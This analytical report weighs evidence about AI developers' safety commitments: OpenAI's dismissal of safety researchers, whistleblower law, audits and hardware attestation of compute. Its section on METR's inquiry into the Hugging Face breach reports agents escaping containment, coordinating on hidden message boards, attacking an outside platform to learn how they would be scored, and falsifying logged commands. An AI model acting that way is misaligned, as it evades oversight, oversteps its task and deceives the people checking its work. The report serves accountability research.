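OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around 1 October. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, the company had been trying to find the source of details about Astra's design that an article revealed in September. Its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing design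 details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly in messages set to disappear.

OpenAI publicly gave only general reasons for firing the researchers. It wrote that an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as adding that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers report more specific explanations.

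| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face breach | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |
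| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes |

In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues also denied being the source of the September article. They wrote that colleagues were repeating an allegation about a board-level memo, and that OpenAI had never raised this allegation with them.

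Very little of this is documented. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason orally, not in writing. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. It may have had good reasons to withhold them, because the researchers could sue and a full account of a leak can reveal the leaked information again.

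Both sides could also be sincere. OpenAI may see mishandling where Korbak saw ordinary work with an outside investigator. Comparing a dated copy of the policy with the dates of his messages would show whether he broke a rule that existed at the time. Any messages that have disappeared may be impossible to check, which makes it harder for whichever side is telling the truth to prove its account.

Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI on 29 October to explain by 13 November what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers say they never gave outsiders confidential information. If they are right, OpenAI dismissed them for routine contact with outside experts, which might frighten their colleagues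 more than dismissing a leaker would.

Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah stress in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that Altman had called "employee-like access" for outside evaluators "a great idea" less than three weeks earlier. The contrast is striking, though all three writers help whistleblowers professionally. It counts against OpenAI only if contact with evaluators was the real reason.

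The effect on other employees does not depend on who is right. If safety staff cannot tell which conversations could cost them their jobs, they will probably have fewer of them, and outsiders should read less into their silence. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which means many were willing to take a position together. If far fewer signed a similar petition now, that would suggest the dismissals had frightened people.

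Disputes have also arisen outside OpenAI. A former engineer sued xAI in a California court in June 2026, alleging that it had fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about safety and bias in Grok (Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). The lawsuit could produce better evidence than a public argument because each side can demand the other's documents, but a settlement could keep those documents private.

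### Weighing an insider's account

The allegation about the exit agreements is the best supported of these. Vox obtained the documents and OpenAI admitted that the provision existed, so readers did not have to trust the people who leaked them. No comparable evidence about the dismissals is public.

Without documents, the weight of a witness's account depends largely on what the witness could have known. Korbak knows what OpenAI told him and Beiermeister knows what she objected to, but only the people who decided to dismiss them know the reasons.

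Several reports can also come from one source. The accounts of the phone checks in the Free Press Journal and the lawmakers' letter both appear to come from The Wall Street Journal, so they count as one piece of evidence. The three researchers each describe a separate conversation with OpenAI, but they wrote their letter together, so it does not count as three independent accounts.

Later events can corroborate a warning better than another witness can. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin takes this from the lawmakers' letter, which cites The New York Times. The breach makes the warning much more credible, because the employees could not have known it would happen. However, journalists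 look for warnings that came true, and employees may have given other warnings that did not come true.

The lawmakers also noted that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its reply to an earlier congressional letter. A company's official answers can thus leave out concerns that an insider would raise.

Witnesses have motives too. People who have lost their jobs may want to clear their names, and people who still hold equity lose money if their criticism lowers the company's value. Kokotajlo's willingness to give up nearly $2 million is strong evidence that he believed what he said, but weaker evidence that he was right.

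Employees who speak publicly are also not typical of those with relevant knowledge. Worried employees are more likely to leave, and people with savings and other job offers risk less by speaking than people whose visas depend on their employer. Safety researchers speak publicly fairly often, but finance and infrastructure staff almost never do, even though they keep the compute records and would be better witnesses to a broken compute pledge.

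Even a careful company will have some critics. If one in 200 former employees would accuse it of recklessness, 2,000 departures would produce ten accusers (these numbers are also illustrative). The existence of those ten would show little, so outsiders should look at how specific the accusations are. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes Kokotajlo's comment that OpenAI's leaders were "recklessly racing", which is an opinion that nobody can test. A ledger could disprove a more specific claim, such as that a team received 1% to 2% of the company's compute.

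Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. The speaker of the New York City Council asked him to appear at a hearing in October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). His warning is general, so it does not show whether Anthropic has kept any particular commitment.

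### What the law protects

Most American whistleblower laws that cover private companies protect people who report illegal acts. But a company can break a safety promise or take a grave risk without breaking any law. For example, if OpenAI never supplied the compute it pledged, it may have done nothing illegal, and an employee who reported the shortfall might have no protection.

Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face breach to illustrate the gap in whistleblower protection. It is unclear whether current federal law would have protected an employee who foresaw that a model might escape its test environment and warned a government body. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations.

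| Law | Who can report | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and certain colleagues |
| EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act, including acts that defeat its purpose | The employer or public authorities, and the public in limited cases |
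| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in the US Congress | Employees, and contractors too in a version from June 2026 | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a violation of law | The employer, federal authorities or Congress |

SB 53 protects employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken, but only if the danger meets its high threshold for catastrophic risk. It also excludes most of a company's staff. Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. Earlier drafts also covered some contractors and advisers.

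This narrowing matters less when a company has broken the law. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of a state or federal statute, including SB 53, to a government agency. An engineer outside the safety team could therefore report that a company had ignored its own safety framework, but would have much weaker protection for reporting a danger the framework did not mention.

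SB 53 would not have clearly protected the three OpenAI researchers either, even if they had been raising an alarm. Its list of recipients for protected disclosures does not include journalists, METR or other outside safety groups. An employee who wants the law's protection has to report to the government or within the company, so the public may never hear about the concern.

Europe's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. The EU whistleblower directive's protection against retaliation was due to cover reports of AI Act breaches from August 2026. Someone in San Francisco could use the channel to report on a model sold in Europe, but would probably struggle to enforce the directive's protection against an American employer.

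Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. Congress had enacted none of these by late August 2026. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, consider Grassley's bill the best of them. Under that bill, a whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that a danger exists, and companies cannot use employment contracts to force disputes into private arbitration.

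Even that bill would be poorly suited to structural commitments. An employee who revealed that a safety team had received 2% of compute instead of 20% would have to argue that the shortfall created a specific danger, which would be hard when the harm might be years away.

Anthropic's employees gained some protection when the company listed its shares, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud. An employee who believed that Anthropic had deliberately misdescribed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to investors could rely on the Act to report this. OpenAI's employees have no equivalent protection for reporting that the Safety and Security Committee is weaker than the company claims, unless they can connect the claim to investor fraud or another violation of law.

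### Whistleblowing policies as evidence

A company can promise whistleblowers more protection than the law requires, for example by covering reports that it has broken its own commitments. Its whistleblowing policy shows whether it has done so, but few developers have made theirs public. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2025 that only one of the seven companies it assessed, OpenAI, had published its full policy, and that it did so only after the press exposed its exit agreements. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes an anonymous channel for reporting breaches, but this description is less informative than a full whistleblowing policy.

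SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal channel through which covered employees can report concerns anonymously. Developers must give the person who made a report monthly updates and inform directors and officers of reports at least every quarter. The law does not require them to publish their policy for the channel. The EU's code of practice lists publishing a whistleblower policy as one possible sign of a healthy attitude to risk, so a company can sign the code without publishing one.

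A useful policy would cover former employees and contractors, name at least one recipient outside the company, and override any confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement that conflicts with it. Outsiders can check for these terms in a few minutes, but the terms don't guarantee that the company will honor them, as Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement showed. The promise would be stronger if employees could enforce it in court, which is more likely if the company writes it into their contracts.

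Figures on how often employees use a reporting channel would be better evidence than the policy's text, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not appear to publish any. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual report with combined, anonymous information about the reports the office receives under SB 53. The annual report will not cover concerns that employees raise only inside their companies.

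The total number of reports would be hard to interpret on its own. A company that received none might have no problems, or its staff might not trust the channel. A high total can come largely from a few people. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received nearly 25,000 whistleblower tips in its 2024 financial year, but two people sent more than 14,000 of them. A company could give a clearer picture by publishing how many people made reports, how many reports it confirmed, what it changed as a result, and how many of the people who made reports still worked there a year later.

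## Investigators and auditors with inside access: the inquiry into OpenAI's Hugging Face breach

Employees who reveal what they know may lose their jobs, and outsiders still have to decide how much to believe them. Investigators and auditors can avoid part of this problem by reading a company's records themselves, if the company gives them access or a court forces it to. OpenAI has faced both kinds of scrutiny over one incident. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing escaped from an environment that should have been isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of it days later, when Hugging Face contacted the company.

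### METR's six days inside OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, investigate the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety group. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which discloses more than usual about the terms of the inquiry.

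OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice. They spent six days on its premises in total. METR took no payment, but it used free credits, which it valued at roughly $400,000, to run OpenAI's models.

The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the message board the agents had used to coordinate. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for any further data. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too.

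For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI ran a broader search and supplied nearly 1,200, some of which METR already had. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, it would have relied on less than a quarter of the transcripts it eventually used.

METR also tested whether the larger set was complete. It took 100 random messages from the board, looked in the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one, and estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Comparing two sets of records is a good way to check a company's disclosure because one can reveal gaps in the other. The comparison would not have revealed agents that the company had removed from both sets of records, but METR noticed no sign of this.

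METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an automated system would score their test. Many joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

OpenAI itself disclosed some of the facts at the Black Hat security conference about a week after the inquiry began, according to Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR's most useful addition seems to be its account of the agents' motives, because it could support that account with the agents' own reasoning. METR also warned that agents had falsified some of the recorded commands in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case it found was a small and obvious test, but it could not rule out subtler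 ones.

### What METR could not check

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, nearly all of them about the models. METR did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach had spread, or whether the planned fixes would be enough. It also did not ask whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or how training had produced the behaviour. METR thinks a full investigation should trace such behaviour to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

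None of the seven questions concerned decisions by OpenAI's managers. On 27 June, staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop its agents' suspicious activity. That date falls within the period OpenAI set for the inquiry, but almost all the transcripts METR read came from 7 July or later. The report therefore doesn't show who knew about the early signs, or whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee. These are probably the most important gaps for a reader interested in OpenAI's structural commitments.

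OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report, although it had agreed that METR could describe the scope and terms of its work. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR states at the top that it noted any other removal important to its conclusions, so readers learn whether the missing material mattered even though they can't see it.

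METR's wish to be invited again also influenced the report, though less visibly. In a footnote, the investigators admit that they worried about discouraging companies from allowing such inquiries, and that this worry affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, and it shows that an investigator who takes no fee can still depend on a company's goodwill.

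The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run this same OpenAI model. The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR found no case of them lying but was not confident it would have noticed.

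### California's allegations

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* covers OpenAI's own conduct, which METR's terms excluded. It compares what OpenAI told the public about its testing with what the state believes happened.

| Subject | OpenAI's assurance, as the state describes it | The state's allegation |
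|---|---|---|
| Containment | It tested models in secure environments that would stop them from causing damage outside | The environment was "flawed and exploitable", and OpenAI lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing |
| Monitoring | It kept experiments under strict control and constant oversight | OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped |
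| Safeguards | It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections while training and testing its models |

The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. No court has ruled on any of these claims. The state makes them on "information and belief", which means it thinks they are true but does not claim to know so first-hand, and it mostly paraphrases OpenAI's assurances.

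Some of the allegations have more support than others. The figure of 80 is fairly strong evidence because the state says OpenAI supplied it, but a total doesn't show how serious the incidents were. METR's report somewhat supports the claim that the attack was foreseeable, because several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The report does not make clear when OpenAI first noticed the boards.

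OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned behaviour. He pointed to stronger safeguards, a new framework for identifying such behaviour, and the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

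The point about other labs has some basis. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that groups such as METR have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or restrain those models only through written instructions. But even if the whole industry shared this weakness, that would not make OpenAI's assurances true. If the independent reports OpenAI refers to are METR's, they are also a poor answer to the state's main charge, because METR had agreed not to assess the safeguards.

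### What a court can compel

An invited investigator who is refused information can only note the refusal in the report or leave. Once a lawsuit is under way, the state can demand internal documents, send written questions that OpenAI must answer under oath, and question executives in person. If OpenAI disobeyed an order to produce evidence, the judge could fine it or treat disputed facts as proved against it. The state could ask for the emails of 27 June, the internal policies OpenAI allegedly broke, and the committee's minutes. OpenAI could object to some of these demands, for example by claiming documents contain confidential legal advice.

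A court can also order changes. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of creating a public nuisance, which in law means a harm to rights that the whole community shares. It wants an injunction, the surrender of profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation. The size of the fines would depend on how the judge counted violations. Eighty incidents would come to $200,000, while a million misled users would come to $2.5 billion. (The million is an illustration.)

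A group of state attorneys general acted early to protect the evidence, asking OpenAI on 4 August to preserve all potentially relevant documents and data (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). A letter cannot force a company to do this, but it makes any later deletion much harder to excuse in court.

Legal powers do not guarantee quick access, though. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that Bonta issued a subpoena in September. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, OpenAI gave three invited researchers far more raw evidence in August than it gave the state in the following two months.

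The difference makes sense because a company has good reason to be more open with people who will not assess its fault. METR had agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, whereas the state can use whatever it receives to prove that the company broke the law.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes, offers a way to reduce this problem. It can compel evidence, but federal law bars people who sue for damages from using its reports in court, so companies have less to lose by being candid. AI has no such body. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", and for laws requiring both after sufficiently severe incidents.

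### Levels of assurance in routine audits

Both inquiries began after the harm, whereas an auditor would examine the same kinds of records on a schedule, before anything had gone wrong. Brundage and colleagues proposed such a system in January 2026. Under their definition, a frontier AI auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards.

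The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. In the Hugging Face attack, about 95% of the agents came from a research model that OpenAI said it never intended to release, so an audit of OpenAI's products alone would have missed that model.

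Audits can differ greatly in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much to rely on each audit.

| Level | Typical length | Basis for the auditor's conclusions | What the audit could detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Mostly the company's own statements, plus tests of one system | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
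| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Mostly direct evidence, including decision records and staff interviews | Carelessness, selective reporting, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Access to every system and decision, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
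| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware itself | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level of audit for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January they thought the third was very difficult and the fourth infeasible, but that both might become possible in 2027 with enough investment. Their cost estimates are very uncertain and may be too low for complicated cases. METR's free credits alone were worth about as much as a first-level audit.

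An audit at the second level would suit most of the structural commitments that outsiders cannot check today. The auditors would see records of releases, escalated concerns and compute allocation. They could probably have established how much compute OpenAI's records assigned to its Superalignment team. But Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors at the lower levels will have to trust much of what a company says about its compute, so they might not notice chips the company left out of its records.

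The proposal also sets rules for access and independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. From the third level up, someone other than the company would have to fund the audit. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Boards would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary or redacted version.

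### Reviewing a company against its own policy

A compliance review is a narrower kind of audit that checks whether a company did what it promised in its own policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already calls for one about once a year, though the result can stay private.

The policy's deadline for a risk analysis shows how such a review could work. The analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic privately deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

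The reviewer would first have to restate the promise as a claim that evidence could disprove. This means specifying what counts as a decision, who can make one, and what a finished analysis must contain. If the promise is too vague for this, the reviewer should report that nobody can test it.

The reviewer would then collect a list of the models in use inside the company, the dated records of decisions about them, and the finished analyses. Since the company would supply the list, the reviewer should compare it with computing logs and staff accounts. It would be a serious finding if the list omitted a model that hundreds of employees had used.

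The basic test is to count the days between each decision and the matching analysis. A careful reviewer would also look for models with worrying test results but no recorded decision, because a company could avoid the deadline by never formally making one. Interviews would help, since an engineer might remember a manager putting off the decision.

Checking only a sample would save time but could easily miss a breach. Suppose the company made 20 such decisions in a year and missed the deadline twice. The chance that a random sample of five would include neither breach is:

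(15 ÷ 20) × (14 ÷ 19) ≈ 55%

With a sample of ten, the chance would still be about 24%. For a promise that comes up this rarely, the reviewer should check every case. (The numbers are illustrative.)

The review should end in a published opinion, and financial auditing offers four standard forms:

- **Unmodified:** the company met the deadline in every case.
- **Qualified:** it met the deadline except in the cases described, for example one analysis that was nine days late.
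- **Adverse:** it missed the deadline so often that its claim to follow the policy is wrong.
- **Disclaimer:** the reviewer could not obtain enough evidence to reach a view.

The last of these would be especially useful to outsiders, because a reviewer who lacked evidence of compliance would have to say so. The coalition that reviewed OpenAI's concessions could only presume that the company was complying.

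An unmodified opinion would show that Anthropic had used the procedure on time, but not that any analysis was sound or had changed what the company did with the model. To judge this, a reviewer would have to read the analyses and compare the company's plans before and after each one, and reasonable experts could disagree about the result.

### What developers have agreed to

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, an agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. He called it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and strong internal controls (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Mascellino says it also covers board oversight (2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants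 Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that the companies had since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and had set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. If the companies name their auditors, outsiders will be able to check whether the first deadline was met.

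Under these deadlines, the companies are due to hire auditors before the control standards are ready. This is a weakness because auditors need meaningful standards to audit against, as Brundage and colleagues stress. An auditor could start by checking a company against its existing safety policy. But if the contract fixes the audit's scope before the standards are ready, the company may find it easy to leave out whatever they add.

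A "morally binding" agreement does not let anyone sue a company for failing to hire an auditor. It may still have some legal force, because California's lawsuit alleges that statements about safety were misleading and violated the state's consumer law. A company that falsely claimed to have passed an independent audit could face the same accusation.

It is also unclear who would judge whether an audit was good enough. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the agreement as a path towards an industry standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. An industry standards body could work quickly and would understand the technology, but the companies it was meant to restrain would strongly influence its rules.

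Brundage and colleagues prefer a nonprofit "auditor of auditors". It would set standards, subject to the government's final approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Until then, American accountants had largely regulated their own audits of listed companies, so the precedent counts against leaving oversight to the industry.

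Anthropic has gone further than the others by planning to embed outside evaluators. Embedded evaluators could follow a decision as it developed and notice what was missing from the records, which METR could hardly do in six days. But they might come to share the outlook of the people they worked with.

The AI Evaluator Forum's published conditions for such arrangements are a useful test. METR's inquiry at OpenAI met the condition that payment must not depend on the findings, since there was no payment. It did not clearly meet the condition that evaluators have full editorial control, because OpenAI could remove any non-public information. Anthropic's plan will be much more informative if the evaluators can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval, even if they must withhold some evidence.

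The staff whom evaluators interview also need protection. Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with METR. His account is disputed, but employees who believe it may tell the next investigator less.

### Payment, secrecy and expertise

An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to be lenient. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work for the company. Requiring auditors to disclose such ties helps, but changing who pays them probably helps more. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits of factories. Some auditors worked under the usual system, in which each factory chose and paid its own. Others were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that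 someone might check their readings. The randomly assigned auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The six AI companies could copy this by paying into a common fund and letting a separate body assign the auditors. Nothing reported so far about the Joint Commitment suggests they plan to. The Gujarat auditors were measuring pollution, however, and a second visit can check a pollution reading more easily than an auditor's judgement about a safety committee.

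Companies have reason to worry about leaks, especially if rivals share the same auditors. Other industries handle similar risks with supervised reading rooms, monitored laptops and contracts that make auditors liable for breaches, and Brundage and colleagues would use all three. METR's report suggests that secrecy need not prevent a useful publication, since OpenAI withheld technical details but METR still published its main findings. But a company can also call something a trade secret because it is embarrassing. An independent referee could settle such disputes if the company agreed in advance to accept the referee's decision.

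The shortage of qualified people may be harder to solve. METR has investigated OpenAI and reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, and six companies are now due to hire auditors within weeks of one another. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors could bring in specialist subcontractors, and that an accreditation programme could help the field grow. Their independence rules would make the shortage worse at first, because many people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have recently worked for a developer and would have to wait before auditing.

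AI can do some of the work, and METR says that without AI it could not have handled so much data in the time available. But using the audited company's own model to read the evidence creates a conflict of interest that financial auditors never faced. As a precaution, a rival developer's model could check a sample of the conclusions. This would take fairly little effort, but the audited company would have to let a competitor's model read its records.

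## Technical attestation: could computer chips prove how computing power was used?

An auditor who reads a company's computing records still has to trust that the company kept them honestly. Technical attestation could reduce the need for that trust by having the chips, or sensors attached to them, produce records that the company could not easily forge. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which grew out of a workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers, lists possible applications, including private but verifiable reports of how much compute a developer used.

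Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips promises to use at least 10% of its compute for safety research every quarter. Its chips can supply 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, so at least 21.6 million must go to safety research. To prove that it had kept the promise without revealing its research, the developer would have to list its chips, record what each one did, make the records impossible to edit later, show that none were missing, and publish only the total. Researchers have designed methods for most of these steps, mainly for treaties between rival states, but no developer appears to have combined them to prove that it kept a promise about safety research.

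### Listing the chips

The developer would start by giving an auditor a list of its chips, with the type, serial number and location of each. Many chips can confirm their identity with a digital signature, a code that a device computes from a message using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code came from that device and that nobody has changed the message since. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) describes a device with a unique built-in pair of keys and a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches for them.

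The auditor could send each listed chip a random number to sign. A correct reply would show that the chip was genuine and that the developer had not listed it twice under different names. The replies would not reveal chips missing from the list, and the developer could inflate its reported safety share by leaving some out. If the developer had another 20,000 unlisted chips, its true safety share would be 8.3% (21.6 ÷ 259.2), not 10%.

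The auditor would therefore need evidence from outside the company. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI hardware and found that some of the simplest are usable now. Inspectors can visit data centres, and cloud companies already record their customers' chip-hours for billing. A register tracking each chip from factory to destruction would need some engineering but no new science. Ansari also cites an estimate that a system for checking chips' rough locations would cost less than $1 million over several years. It would time each chip's replies to servers in known places, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal can travel faster than light.

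### Recording each job

Signed job records depend on secure hardware, which is circuitry that protects a chip's secret keys and controls which software the chip runs, even if the chip's owner tries to interfere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that such a chip records what software runs and restricts what that software can do.

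*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chips start only with approved system software. When loading a job, the developer would declare whether it was training a model or running one, and where the model and data were. The system software would check this declaration and sign a certificate. To prove what share of computing power went to safety, the certificate would also need the number of chip-hours and a project label. The developer would supply the label, so the signature would show that the label was attached at the time but not that it was correct.

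The signed reports that chips produce today contain much less than an auditor would need to check how computing power was used. When a recent Nvidia chip starts a protected job, its report lists the chip's identity, firmware version, driver state and memory-protection settings, according to the security company Fortanix. An auditor could not tell from this how long the chip worked or for which team.

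*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that comes closer. The prototype records a training job, including the model and dataset, and signs the record so that someone else can check it later. But it signs every record with one pair of keys held by the platform, so a developer that ran the platform could sign false records. To prevent this, either an outsider would have to hold the secret key or each chip would need its own.

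### Preventing later edits

A cryptographic commitment fixes the contents of a record without revealing them. The developer runs the record through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one word of the file produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly find another file that produces the same string. The developer would send these strings to the auditor every day and keep the files. It should add a random number to each file before hashing it, or a competitor who saw the strings could guess likely contents and test the guesses.

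Months later, the auditor could ask for any file and recompute its string. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya treats a missing or altered file as an outright failure by the company.

This would stop a developer from relabelling last year's product research as safety work after a journalist asked what share went to safety. The developer should commit to its definition of safety research in the same way, since OpenAI described its compute pledge more broadly a year after making it. But a commitment only preserves what the developer wrote, so if the original record was false, the auditor will later receive the same false record.

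### Accounting for the whole fleet

A developer might also delete an unfavorable certificate before committing to it. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a secure count of the certificates it has issued. If a chip's count was 4,000 and the developer handed over 3,990 of its certificates, the auditor would know that ten were missing. The auditor could also compare the total hours on all the certificates with the total the listed chips could have supplied.

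If the certificates cover 171.6 million chip-hours, including 21.6 million for safety, safety's share is 12.6% of the recorded hours but 10% of the fleet's full capacity of 216 million. During the other 44.4 million hours, the chips may have been idle or doing work that the developer hid. Dividing by capacity removes the incentive to hide work on listed chips, because every unexplained hour lowers the share. But it also penalises a developer whose chips often break down.

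A fixed amount of compute would be easier to prove than a share. Baker and colleagues point out that when a rule only requires some work to happen, the verifier just has to confirm that it did. If the developer had promised 21.6 million chip-hours instead of 10%, unlisted chips would not matter. Read literally, OpenAI's pledge was for a fixed amount, but OpenAI never published the figure.

With either kind of promise, the developer could overstate how much computing power it used for safety. It might count the same job twice, submit code containing computations it never performed, or reserve chips for safety researchers who barely used them. Chip-hours are a crude measure, because Baker and colleagues report that an AI chip may work at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of its maximum speed. An auditor could search for duplicate jobs and rerun random parts of others to see whether the results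 matched.

### Comparing the records with the chips' electricity use

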